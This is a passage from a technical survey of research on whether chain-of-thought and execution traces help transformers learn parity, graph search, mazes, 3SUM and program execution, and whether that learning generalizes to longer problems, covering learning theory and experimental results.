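The parity of the entire string is a special case, because the histogram includes the number of ones, which determines parity. This fits the earlier finding that answer-only models learned parity on 30-bit strings by counting ones, then failed on unfamiliar counts. Low globality suggests that a model can learn a task in-distribution, but the rule it learns may still fail on harder instances.

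In the cycle task, the answer-only model has to distinguish one cycle of 2n nodes from two cycles of n. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. Even n edges are rarely enough to tell the two cases apart. With 14 nodes, well under 1% of random sets of seven edges form the complete cycle or unbroken path that would do so. The depth-first search trace reduces the globality to 3.

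Easier training problems can also partly substitute for step labels. Abbe and colleagues found that an answer-only model failed to learn 14-node cycle graphs when it trained only on graphs of that size. With smaller graphs mixed in, starting at four nodes, it began to improve within 30,000 updates and learned the sizes in order of difficulty. Models trained with the search trace still learned much faster.

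### A scratchpad without labels

Abbe and colleagues call a scratchpad "agnostic" if the model may write anything in it and only the final answer affects the loss. Such a scratchpad gives the model extra computation and memory, but they conjecture that it doesn't remove the barrier, and that a transformer trained from scratch can still efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the globality of the original task stays constant as inputs grow.

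They prove part of this for a variant of the cycle task. The graph has 3n nodes in n layers of three. Each node has an edge to a node in the next layer, and the last layer leads back to the first. The nodes form either one large cycle or three separate ones, and the model has to decide whether the three nodes in the first layer are on the same cycle.

The edges between two layers are a shuffle of three items. The answer depends on whether all n shuffles together put the items back where they started, and doing the shuffles in a different order can change the result. A network with random initial settings for its positions is not biased toward any order, so every reordered version of the task would be equally hard for it. These versions have so little in common that the network cannot make progress on most of them at once. Abbe and colleagues show that its training updates are almost the same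 as if the answers were random, with a difference that shrinks exponentially as n grows.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The network has polynomial size, with random initial weights and independent random encodings for the positions.
- Each input token can attend to every other, whereas most language models allow attention only to earlier tokens.
- Training uses gradient descent on the average loss over all possible problems, with a polynomial number of updates and limits on their size and precision.
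- With a scratchpad, the loss is also an average over everything the network might write.

The researchers note that some of these assumptions matter. For example, a positional encoding that marked the relevant bits could probably make a high-globality parity task learnable. The theorem doesn't cover pretrained models, which may write useful steps before reinforcement learning starts to reward their answers. For training from scratch, however, the theorem gives a clear reason to expect that more computation alone will not be enough on tasks like this one.

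### Dots in place of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested the value of extra computation by replacing the trace with meaningless filler tokens in a problem called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short digit strings and has to decide whether it contains three strings whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in each position. For example, the list 01, 10, 73, 27 contains such a triple, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do their second digits.

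One version of the trace lists the sum of every pair, which for this list gives 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. The model can then check each sum against the remaining inputs, and 83 matches 27. No sum depends on any other, so a transformer can compute them all in parallel. If the output contains only dots, the model can compute one sum in the hidden states at each dot, then check at the final token whether any sum has a match.

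Pfau and colleagues trained transformers with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million problems. They varied what appeared between the question and the answer:

| Training examples | Output at test | Number of inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Answer only | 12 | 66%, close to guessing |
| Half dots, half pair sums | Dots, then answer | 12 | 100% |
| Dots only | Dots, then answer | 14 | About 71%, no better than answers only |
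| Half dots, half a serial trace | Dots, then answer | 12 and 14 | No better than answers only |

The second row shows that a model can benefit from extra tokens without writing any steps. The answer-only model did much worse, even with five times as many passes through the data. To check that the model used the dots in its computation, Pfau and colleagues froze most of a trained model, gave it fewer dots and retrained only its last attention layer. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original dots.

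The third row shows that this ability did not develop from dots and answers alone. The successful model had seen correct pair sums in half of its training examples, so it needed the labels to learn the method, even though it could later work without writing them. The kind of step also mattered, since learning the serial trace did not help the model use dots. In that trace, the model checks a triple's second digits only if the first digits add up to zero, so later steps depend on earlier results.

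Dots are also useful for fewer problems than written steps. *State over Tokens (2025)* describes reasoning tokens as the state that carries a computation from one pass to the next. A dot is the same whatever the model has just computed, so it cannot carry a result forward. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer with polynomially many dots stays within TC⁰, a class that complexity theorists do not expect to include general graph search. Dots may help with many independent sums, but they are unlikely to replace written steps for following a long path.

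When Pfau and colleagues wrote, filler did not help commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on common question sets, but more recent models benefit somewhat. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on a two-step question about letter positions, and Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6% on adding two recalled facts. The filler had to come after the question, where the model could use it to process what it had read. These gains are much smaller than those on 3SUM, and they don't show whether filler helps with more steps than a model has practised. Pfau and colleagues report no test on problems longer than those in training either.

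### Traces from the wrong maze

Another way to remove a trace's useful content while keeping its format is to use a trace from a different problem. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with their A* search logs. Each training example contained a maze, the search log from an unrelated maze, and the correct path through the original maze. They compared training on these swapped traces with training on correct traces and training on the path alone.

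The small models in the table below have about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Qwen3-8B is a pretrained language model fine-tuned on 50,000 mazes, with the search log written in structured English. Each column heading names the method that generated the test mazes. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while the other two kinds are more like caves.

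| Model and training mazes | Training target | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Wilson | Path only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Small, Wilson | Correct trace | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Small, Wilson | Swapped trace | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Small, Searchformer | Correct trace | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
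| Small, Searchformer | Swapped trace | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | Path only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | Correct trace | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | Swapped trace | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

On most tests, the small models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and on some they did much better. Where the comparison is available, both did far better than models trained on the path alone. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search log, so they cannot have been solving the mazes by running A* in the scratchpad. A second run with different starting weights gave similar results for the models trained on Searchformer mazes.

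This is strong evidence that a trace doesn't have to be correct to help a small model learn to solve mazes. It is weaker evidence that step labels are unnecessary, because the answer is itself a sequence of steps. Even with a swapped trace, the model receives a correct label for every cell on the path. Parity and 3SUM answers each provide only one label, which may be why dots alone did not help on 3SUM. Training on mazes with dots in place of the search log would show whether the swapped traces helped by more than adding computation.

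The models with correct traces may also have had trouble finishing their output. Among those trained on Searchformer mazes, 31% of responses contained a malformed trace, compared with 4% for swapped traces; for Wilson mazes, the figures were 36% and 10%. Valmeekam and colleagues report that models often kept writing until they reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. A model trained to write out a real search can fail to complete it in an unfamiliar maze, while one trained to write an unrelated log can finish the log and move on to the path. Some of the advantage of swapped traces could therefore come from more reliable output.

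The results for Qwen3-8B suggest the opposite. Training on swapped traces was worse than training on the path alone on four of the five test sets, and the exception was a difference between 0.2% and 0.7%. Correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78.2% to 99.3%. These mazes tend to have long corridors, so they may require longer paths, but the researchers did not control the number of moves. Valmeekam and colleagues consider the pretrained results largely consistent with the others because training on swapped traces greatly improved on the model before fine-tuning. But so did training on the path alone, so the improvement doesn't show that the traces helped.

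None of these comparisons directly tests easy-to-hard transfer, because the test sets differ in the type of maze and not specifically in the amount of search. A separate experiment did test harder problems, but only with correct traces. A model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes with search logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those with logs of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2% of those with logs of 4,000 to 4,500. The experiment did not include models trained on swapped traces or on paths alone, so it cannot show whether correct labels slowed this decline.

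### When correct steps make learning harder

Correct labels can also hinder a model, as the sorted trace did when the task was to find the most frequent symbol. The path-star task shows how this can happen even when every label is part of the right answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the task in 2024, and *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) examines why it is difficult.

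Each graph has several arms that start at the same node. The model receives the edges in random order, along with the start node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. Here is a small example with three arms:

```
Graph:    s → a → b → t     s → c → d → e     s → f → g → h
Input:    s t ?  g>h  s>c  b>t  f>g  s>a  d>e  a>b  s>f  c>d
Target:   s a b t
```

The only hard choice is the first node after s. To find it, the model has to follow the arm backwards from t to b and then to a. Teacher forcing makes the rest of the path easy because the model is given the correct previous node at each step. It needs only the edge a>b to predict b, and only the edge b>t to predict t. Only one token in each example therefore trains the model to search.

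At test time, a model that has learned this shortcut guesses the first node and follows the edges from there. It reaches the right end 1/D of the time on a graph with D arms, which is one time in three here. Transformers that Frydenlund trained from scratch failed this way even on graphs of nine nodes, with 100 million training examples in every run.

Frydenlund tried several changes to the training data or loss. A run counted as a success if the model wrote more than 95% of the paths correctly.

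| Change | In the example above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide or replace some earlier path nodes | Predict b without seeing a | Works on small graphs |
| Predict all the remaining nodes at each step | After s, rank a above b, and b above t | Works, and better than two methods without a ranking loss |
| List the arm's nodes in any order before the path | b t a, then s a b t | Works in some runs |
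| List the first and last nodes of every arm, in sorted order | a t, c e, f h, then s a b t | Works in 4 of 80 runs |
| Train on trees with side branches, test on stars | Extra branches along the path to t | Works with branches that split in two |
| Name a random node of the correct arm in the question | Ask about b instead of t | Works on small graphs |
| Train on arms of different lengths | Include arms with fewer nodes | Works |

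The two kinds of scratchpad in the table show that adding steps does not necessarily help. When the scratchpad listed pairs of first and last nodes, models learned which nodes belonged in the list and how to sort them, but usually failed to match the two ends of an arm. That matching was the original problem, and the scratchpad did not break it into smaller parts.

A scratchpad that lists the arm backwards, as t b a, makes the task trivial. Each node is then one edge away from the node before it, and the final entry is the first node of the answer. The forward path contains the same nodes, but the model must complete the whole search to produce its first token. When Frydenlund allowed the model to list the nodes in any order, it did not find the easy reverse order. So the benefit of step labels depends on their order, specifically on whether the difficult part comes before or after the tokens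 that would make it easy.

Frydenlund argues that the shortcut is only part of the explanation, because some of the successful changes leave it available. Naming b instead of t in the question still lets the model look up each later node from the one before, but it also creates an easier version of the hard choice, since the model searches back over fewer edges. Hiding earlier nodes and shortening the arms create similar subproblems. Similarly, on the cycle task, adding smaller graphs helped an answer-only model learn larger ones. In both cases, the training data gave the model practice on shorter searches without adding written steps.

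Part of the difficulty comes from the order of the input. In these transformers, a token can use information only from earlier tokens, so the model has to handle edges differently depending on which comes first. When Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm in order but mixed the arms together, the models could learn the task without any of the other changes.

None of the remedies continued to work well as the arms became longer or more numerous. Frydenlund notes that Saparov and colleagues met a similar problem on more general graphs in 2025, and that a depth-first search trace did not solve it. Except in the runs with mixed sizes, each model trained on graphs with a fixed number of arms of a fixed length. The successful runs therefore show how to make a small search learnable, but give little evidence about searches longer than those in training.

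## What can be proved about learning from short traces?

In principle, short traces can teach a model to solve problems of any length. If every step applies the same rule to a state of limited size, the rule has a finite number of cases, and short traces can show all of them. A model that has learned the whole rule can then repeat it as many times as a problem requires. In column addition, for example, each step adds two digits and a carry, which gives 200 cases (10 × 10 × 2) however long the numbers are.

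### What the argument takes for granted

This argument has four premises:

- The same rule applies at every step.
- The training traces cover every case of the rule.
- At each step, the learner finds the current state and the right part of the input.
- The learner stops at the right point.

A small machine shows how much depends on coverage. It has four states, A to D, starts in A and reads a string of bits. Each 1 moves it to the next state, and from D back to A, while a 0 changes nothing. Suppose a learner trains on the traces of all strings of up to three bits:

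```
Seen in training:   A -1-> B     B -1-> C     C -1-> D
Never seen:         D -1-> A

Test input:         1 1 0 1 1 0
Correct trace:      B C C D A A
```

The machine needs three bits to reach D, so no training trace shows what a 1 does there. Even if the learner works out that a 0 never changes the state, it still has to guess this transition. The answer for every string with at least four ones depends on that guess. Such strings make up one of the 16 four-bit strings, 83% of ten-bit strings, and 99.9% of 20-bit strings. Training on four-bit strings would show the missing transition, and longer traces would add nothing new about the rule.

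Two-bit strings already show all four cases of parity (even or odd, followed by 0 or 1), so poor coverage doesn't explain the failures on that task. Anil and colleagues' parity models could not reliably use the right bit in a longer string, and the six-step traces of the cycle task did not show when to stop. Most of the theorems below assume that neither problem occurs.

### How many examples does each kind of training need?

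*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models the repeated rule mathematically. An unknown rule reads a string and adds one token to the end. This repeats T times, and the last token is the answer. The learner sees all T tokens with step-level supervision but only the last with answer-only training. In both cases, the test scores only the answer.

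The number of examples needed depends on how varied the possible rules are. For rules that output 0 or 1, a common measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the possible rules can produce every combination of outputs. If V is the VC dimension and ε is the error rate the learner must reach, then, leaving out some smaller factors, the following numbers of examples are enough:

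- Answer-only training: V · T / ε
- Step-level supervision: V · log T / ε

The trace gives the learner the exact strings the rule was applied to. Without it, the hidden tokens could form any of about 2ᵀ sequences. For some sets of rules, the number of answer-only examples needed must therefore grow with T. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with fewer than V · T / 2 such examples, every learning method has some rule on which its error rate will be at least 25% with a probability of at least 80%.

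In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) removed the log T, so the number of traces needed does not have to grow with their length. They also showed that the number of examples needed when training only on final answers can grow with length at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the rules, so traces can save a great deal of data or almost none.

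Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much a particular kind of trace saves. They consider every wrong rule whose answers are wrong on more than a share ε of inputs, and ask how often it would match the correct rule in both trace and answer. The CoT information is:

I(ε) = min over such wrong rules h of −log P(h matches the correct trace and answer)

The number of examples needed is then proportional to 1/I(ε) instead of 1/ε. Suppose every such rule gives a different trace on at least half of all inputs, but some give a wrong answer on only about 1%. Then I is at least −log 0.5, or 0.69, and one example with a trace is worth about 69 examples with only an answer. If the trace has nothing to do with the answer, I is no larger than for answers alone, and the trace doesn't reduce the number of examples needed.

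In this theory, a trace never increases the number of examples needed if some rule available to the learner produces both the traces and the answers. If the available rules fit the answers but not the traces, trying to match the traces can prevent learning. This resembles the result on the most-frequent-symbol task, where a sorted trace lowered accuracy, though sorting may have been hard for that model to learn rather than impossible for it to represent. The theory does not explain why training on search logs from the wrong maze helped small models, because those logs contained no information about the correct path.

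All these results assume that training and test problems come from the same distribution and take the same number of steps. They can explain why answer-only training fails within the trained range, but they give no guarantee for longer problems. In the four-state machine, a learner that is wrong about the move from D makes no errors on three-bit strings, so it meets the requirement. Hanneke and colleagues construct an extreme set of rules, with infinite VC dimension, for which problems with an even number of steps are trivial to learn and those with an odd number are impossible, even from traces.

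### Enough data, but no practical way to learn

A small number of sufficient examples does not mean that a computer can find the rule quickly. For a finite set of M possible rules, Joshi and colleagues prove that the following number of examples is enough with either kind of training, whatever the number of steps:

(2/ε) · (log M + log(1/δ))

Here δ is the allowed probability that learning fails. A four-state machine that reads bits has eight transitions with four possible destinations each, so M is 4⁸, or 65,536. About 3,100 examples are enough for 1% error with 99% confidence. With 20 states, the number of examples rises only to about 25,000, but the number of possible machines rises to about 10⁵². A learner with traces can read the transitions directly, but a learner with only answers needs a way to search these machines, which the theorem doesn't provide.

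Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a related result about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, they show that rewarding only the outcome need not require much more data than rewarding each step. The difference is at most polynomial in the number of steps, and they suggest that any larger gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

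This is consistent with the linear gap that Joshi and colleagues found, since a gap linear in T is also polynomial in T. It also allows large differences in practice. For models that check traces, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) calculates that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

Outcome supervision in this literature can also give the learner more information than answer-only training does. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), for instance, defines it as showing the learner every step and the final result, but not which steps were correct. The theorem of Jia and colleagues also requires good data coverage, meaning that the training data include the relevant states and actions often enough. It therefore does not cover cases like the missing transition from D.

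These results don't conflict with the globality barrier, which concerns training by gradient descent, not the amount of information in the data. Suppose the answer is the parity of a hidden subset of the 40 input bits. There are 2⁴⁰ possible subsets, and each random example rules out any given wrong one with probability one half. After 60 examples, the chance that any wrong subset still fits is less than one in a million. A program could find the right subset by solving equations modulo 2, but gradient descent gets almost no signal from a partly correct subset when the hidden one is large.

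Joshi and colleagues also prove a stronger kind of hardness, which applies to every learning method. In their example, the next bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold. The number of examples needed is at most on the order of d² with either kind of training, however many steps there are. With traces, each step gives a simple constraint on the weights, and linear programming can find suitable weights in polynomial time. With answers alone, no polynomial-time method can learn all such rules unless a standard conjecture about threshold circuits is false. (The conjecture follows from common cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption.)

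This result is consistent with the failure of answer-only models on large graphs within their trained range. But it is about the hardest cases, so a particular task may be much easier. It also doesn't explain why models that learned short problems almost perfectly failed on longer ones.

### From single steps to a longer task

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, address a test task that training never shows from beginning to end. The training data contain only single steps, each with a state and the tokens that should follow. At test time, one predictor handles all the steps in turn. Their bound has roughly this form:

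test loss ≤ (B · k / log 2) · [R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T + C · √(T/n)]

T is the number of steps in the test task, n is the number of training samples for each step, and k is the number of tokens per step. Rᵢ is the average training loss on step i, B is the largest possible loss on a token, and C depends on the size of the network and the required confidence.

The factor k / log 2 converts the average loss per token into a limit on how often a step can be wrong. If the model's most likely token is wrong, the correct token has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least log 2. The average loss over the k tokens of that step is then at least (log 2)/k. With a true average loss of 0.001 per token, ten tokens per step and 20 steps, the chance of any wrong step is at most 29%. At 70 steps, the limit exceeds 100% and is no longer informative.

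The square-root term allows for the difference between training loss and true loss. If each step had its own predictor, this difference would be about 1/√n per step, or T/√n in total. A shared predictor learns from all nT samples, so its average difference is about 1/√(nT) per step, or √(T/n) over T steps. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore doubles the term if n is fixed. If the total number of samples, nT, is fixed instead, the term grows in proportion to T.

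The sum of the step losses can still grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, and Liang and colleagues construct a task where the final loss does too. So the theorem allows errors to grow faster than the square root of T, and it predicts that small errors accumulate.

It also assumes that the training states for each step have the same distribution as the states in a correct solution of the test task, so only the combination of steps is new. This assumption fails when a parity string grows from 20 to 40 bits, because every state that includes the string is new. For such cases, Liang and colleagues add a penalty for each step, equal to the largest difference between training and test loss that any available predictor could have. The penalty can be large, and nothing in the theorem suggests it will be small on longer inputs. The theorem also fixes the number of steps in advance, so the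 problem of when to stop does not arise.

Their experiments go beyond the main assumption. They fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-4B to apply lists of operations to short strings of symbols, such as reversing or rotating them. Each trace step repeats the current string and the operations still to do. These are the accuracies, averaged over three runs:

| Training problems | Target | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
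|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Trace | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | Trace | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 steps | Answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Trace | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Answer only | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

After training on three-step problems, the model with traces kept about 80% of its initial accuracy at nine steps, while the answer-only model kept about 7%. This suggests that traces help beyond the trained range, although the answer-only model was also less accurate within that range and had only about 1,660 training problems.

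Errors accumulated faster than they would at a constant rate. If the three-step model with traces had been as reliable on each step of the longer problems as on short ones, it would have solved 98% of the nine-step problems instead of 79%. One likely reason is that a nine-step problem starts with a longer list of operations than any in training, so the states are new even though the operations are not. The extra penalty covers this kind of shift.

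In a separate test, Liang and colleagues left one operation out of the multi-step training problems and included it only in single-step examples. The models still solved 85.4% of seven-step problems on average, but only 67.6% when the trace did not record the full state. The proof likewise requires each state to contain everything needed for the next step.

### What gradient descent can learn

None of these theorems shows that a transformer will learn to find the right information in a longer problem. Huang and colleagues prove that it will for their chains of variables, in which each clause applies an action to the previous variable. To write the next value, the model needs the last value it wrote and the clause with the next action. It can find this clause by the variable's name, without counting positions.

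Huang and colleagues train their one-layer transformer in two stages. On one-step problems, the feed-forward part, which processes what attention has gathered, learns what every action does to every value. On two-step problems, attention learns to find the right clause. The theorem depends on how strongly attention concentrates on the two clauses the model needs, because a longer problem adds irrelevant clauses that each take a small share of the attention.

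Suppose a model puts 1% of its attention on the two irrelevant clauses at the last step of a two-step problem. If each irrelevant clause keeps the same weight relative to the useful ones, the 200 irrelevant clauses at the last step of a 101-step problem receive about half of the attention. If the share in the two-step problem is only 0.01%, the share in the 101-step problem is about 1%. A model that solves every short problem may therefore not concentrate its attention enough to solve long ones.

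How strongly attention concentrates on the correct clause depends on the actions. In the easier case, exactly one action leads from any value to any other, as when turning a six-position dial. Huang and colleagues prove that training on one- and two-step problems then gives near-perfect accuracy on chains of up to about dᶜ steps, where d is the vocabulary size and c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. In the harder case, the actions are all the rearrangements of a set of values. Five values have 120 rearrangements, 24 of which take any given value to any other. The wrong clause can therefore lead to the right answer, so training pushes attention less strongly toward the correct one. Here the theorem guarantees accuracy only up to twice the trained length.

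Their experiments show the same contrast. A chain counts as correct only if the model writes every value correctly on its own. After training on five-step chains, the model was nearly perfect at up to 160 steps with six-position turns, but its range was much shorter with rearrangements of five values. On this harder task, its attention to the correct clause also weakened in later steps.

Misleading clauses are only part of the explanation, however. A randomly chosen clause gives the right next value almost as often in the first experiment (one time in six) as in the second (one time in five). The proof also shows that the feed-forward part learns less balanced weights for actions and values on the harder task, which may matter more. The formal theorem guarantees success at twice the trained length but doesn't prove failure beyond that.

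The result predicts the harm that irrelevant input did to the parity models of Anil and colleagues. But it leaves out several other causes of failure. The network has no positional encoding, every variable has a unique name, and each clause is a single unit, so unfamiliar positions and misplaced tokens cannot cause errors. The researchers also fix most of the attention weights at zero and specify how many values the model must write. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that, under more ordinary conditions, a scratchpad gave no benefit on chains of this kind, even without positional encoding.

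Huang and colleagues also prove that a model can train itself to solve longer problems on the harder task. A model trained on one length writes traces for problems twice as long, then trains on those traces. Repeating this about log₂ d times reaches the longest chains that the available variable names allow. In the experiment, the model received correct traces only for five-step chains, then trained on its own traces at 10, 20 and 40 steps. It ended up nearly perfect at up to 160 steps, matching the result on the easier task. No outside check removes wrong traces, so the proof depends on the model being almost always right at each new length before it trains on its traces for that length.

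## Do execution traces help on programs and classical algorithms?

A parity or addition model learns one fixed procedure, but a model that predicts what a program prints has to follow whatever procedure is in its input. Because programs have loops and branches, the model also has to work out which line runs next at each step. The number of rules is still limited, since a line such as `n -= 1` does the same thing in every Python program. Short traces could therefore in principle teach all the rules.

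### The first Python traces

In 2021, Nye and colleagues tested their line-by-line Python traces on a pretrained model with about 137 billion parameters. The first test used synthetic programs with small whole numbers, `if` statements and simple loops. After fine-tuning on 400 programs with three inputs each, the model got 41.5% of the test programs right when it wrote the trace first, and 20% when it answered directly.

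The result on human-written programs was less clear. With only 374 training problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, the better method depended on the scoring. Direct prediction solved 10.3% of the test problems and the scratchpad model 5.1%, counting a problem as solved only if the model was right on all three of its inputs. When each input counted separately, the scratchpad model was slightly ahead, at 24.6% to 22.0%.

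With more training data, the scratchpad model did better than the direct model. The researchers added 17,000 programs that the model itself had written, ran them to get correct traces and outputs, and trained again. The share of problems the scratchpad model got right rose to 17.3%, while the direct model's share fell to 5.1%. Adding millions of single-line examples and traces from a large collection of contest submissions raised the scratchpad model's share to 26.6%, but the researchers did not train a direct model on this extra material.

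These tests show that traces can help a model learn to run short programs, but none of them measures transfer to longer runs. The synthetic training and test programs had the same range of difficulty, and the human-written test set included only the 212 of 500 problems whose traces fit within 512 tokens.

The benefit may also depend on the model writing the trace at test time. In a side experiment on addition, Nye and colleagues retrained scratchpad models to answer directly, and the earlier scratchpad training gave no significant advantage.

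### Full, compact and self-contained traces

A trace that repeats every variable after every line soon becomes long. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, compared it with two shorter alternatives. A compact trace records only the variables that have just changed. For a function that adds the numbers from n down to 1, called with n = 2, the two formats differ like this:

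```
Line run         Full trace      Compact trace
t = 0            n=2, t=0        t=0
while n > 0      n=2, t=0        -
t += n           n=2, t=2        t=2
n -= 1           n=1, t=2        n=1
while n > 0      n=1, t=2        -
t += n           n=1, t=3        t=3
n -= 1           n=0, t=3        n=0
while n > 0      n=0, t=3        -
return t         returns 3       returns 3
```

The other alternative, called a dynamic scratchpad, works like the inductive scratchpad of Abbe and colleagues, so the model sees only the program and one row of the full trace when it writes the next row. Each row must therefore include everything the model could otherwise work out from the earlier rows, such as how many times a `for` loop has run.

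The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained language model, on runs of about 300,000 Python functions. They tested it on CruxEval, a set of short functions that execute about ten lines, and on MBPP functions with nested loops, which execute roughly seven times as many. They also chose three functions that can run for any number of steps, depending on the input. The Collatz function halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1, counting the steps until it reaches 1. The other two are a four-bit binary counter and the Fibonacci sequence.

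| Training target | CruxEval | MBPP, nested loops | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 49.3% | 47.3% | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full trace | 78.7% | 64.5% | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Compact trace | 79.7% | 77.4% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Dynamic scratchpad, one line at a time | 73.3% | 73.1% | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

On the short functions, the full and compact traces both beat answer-only training by about 30 points. On the nested loops, the compact trace kept that lead, but the full trace's lead shrank to 17 points. The two sets contain different kinds of code, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. On the longest runs, the full trace was hardly better than no trace, except on the binary counter. Sequences could have at most 8,192 tokens, so a full trace of several hundred lines may not fit.

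The dynamic scratchpad did worst of the three formats on CruxEval, mostly because of programs that work with strings. When a loop goes through a string one character at a time, the last few steps hint at which character comes next. The dynamic scratchpad doesn't keep those steps, so the model has to count from the beginning every time.

Errors were also distributed differently across the formats. The dynamic model predicted 96.3% of CruxEval states correctly and needed 8.3 steps on average. If its errors were independent, it would complete 0.963⁸·³, or 73%, of the functions, which almost exactly matches its actual rate. The model with full traces predicted only 86.4% of states correctly but completed more functions, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few functions.

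The dynamic model's longest success was 14,055 correct predictions in a row on the binary counter. This is impressive, but the counter's four bits repeat every 16 passes, so the loop count is almost the only new part of the state. There were also only nine inputs. On both Collatz and the counter, the model failed on the second-largest input, 2620, but succeeded on the largest, 3038, which suggests occasional errors rather than a fixed limit on length.

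Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also trained a version that can jump up to ten lines ahead, choosing the jump it is most confident about. It solved the same number of Collatz inputs with 39% of the steps, but only one of the nine counter inputs. On the counter task, its confidence was evidently a poor guide to which jumps were safe.

### Training on short runs and testing on longer ones

These experiments did not divide the training data by number of steps, so they can't show how far a model goes beyond the step counts it was trained on. Sun (2025) set this range explicitly in *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation*. Sun trained transformers with about 154 million parameters from scratch on programs of 5 to 40 lines whose traces have 5 to 103 steps. Each operation is trivial, such as adding 1 or appending an item to a list, and the trace gives the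 line number and any new value.

The longer tests keep every example below the 4,096 tokens used in training, and short examples share training sequences with others, so the positions are mostly familiar. The table gives the share of traces that are correct in every step, averaged over ten random starting points:

| Positional encoding | 90–103 steps (trained range) | 121–142 steps | 172–300 steps | Programs of 41–60 lines, 5–103 steps |
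|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 92.6% | 78.5% | 3.9% | 40.8% |
| None | 99.0% | 91.6% | 14.2% | 46.5% |
| ALiBi | 96.8% | 93.1% | 39.5% | 50.8% |
| Half ALiBi, half none | 98.3% | 97.9% | 93.5% | 57.4% |

Accumulated errors explain the last row well but not the others. The longest runs have about 2.4 times as many steps as those in the first column. At a constant error rate per step, the model with no positional encoding would get about 98% of the longest runs right, and the mixed model about 96%. The mixed model came close to that, but the model with no positional encoding did far worse than predicted. The mixed model uses ALiBi in only half of its attention heads, which resembles Hard-ALiBi, the encoding that made Turing Programs work on long additions.

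Longer programs were harder for this model than longer runs. The programs in the last column need no more steps than those in training, but the best of the ten designs Sun tested got only 64.8% of their traces right. A longer program gives the model more lines to search for the next instruction, and often more branches. No model got any of the longer programs right unless the line numbers in training started at random values.

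Sun's results show that models trained with step-level supervision can generalize to two or three times the trained number of steps on arbitrary simple programs. Because he trained no answer-only models, the results don't show that answer-only training would have done worse.

A model can go much further if software removes the steps it no longer needs. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a small programming language called MicroPy. Each execution step either looks up a definition or value, or replaces an expression with a simpler one. When a procedure finishes, the software deletes its steps and keeps only the result. If a call takes 500 steps and returns "true", only "true" remains in the model's context.

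A transformer with 59.5 million parameters, trained on single steps from random programs with at most 128 lines of trace each, got every token right in all 224,708 lines of the test traces. The test traces came from hand-written programs that copy, add and multiply binary numbers of 2 to 10 bits and solve small logic problems. The longest had 7,552 lines, about 59 times the training limit.

Deletion keeps the model's input short. No test step needed more than about 2,200 tokens of context, while training allowed 4,096. A longer run therefore mainly adds steps of a familiar size, as in the inductive scratchpad of Abbe and colleagues. The result is good evidence that a small network can learn an interpreter's rules almost perfectly and reuse them thousands of times. It is weaker evidence about programs with more variables or definitions to search through, because these would enlarge every input.

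To cover the rules, Xu and colleagues generated some training examples by first choosing a rare combination of nested operations and then building a program that produces it. Training used about 490 billion tokens (250,000 updates of nearly 2 million tokens each). They report a single training run and no model trained only on answers.

### Failures of a model trained on millions of traces

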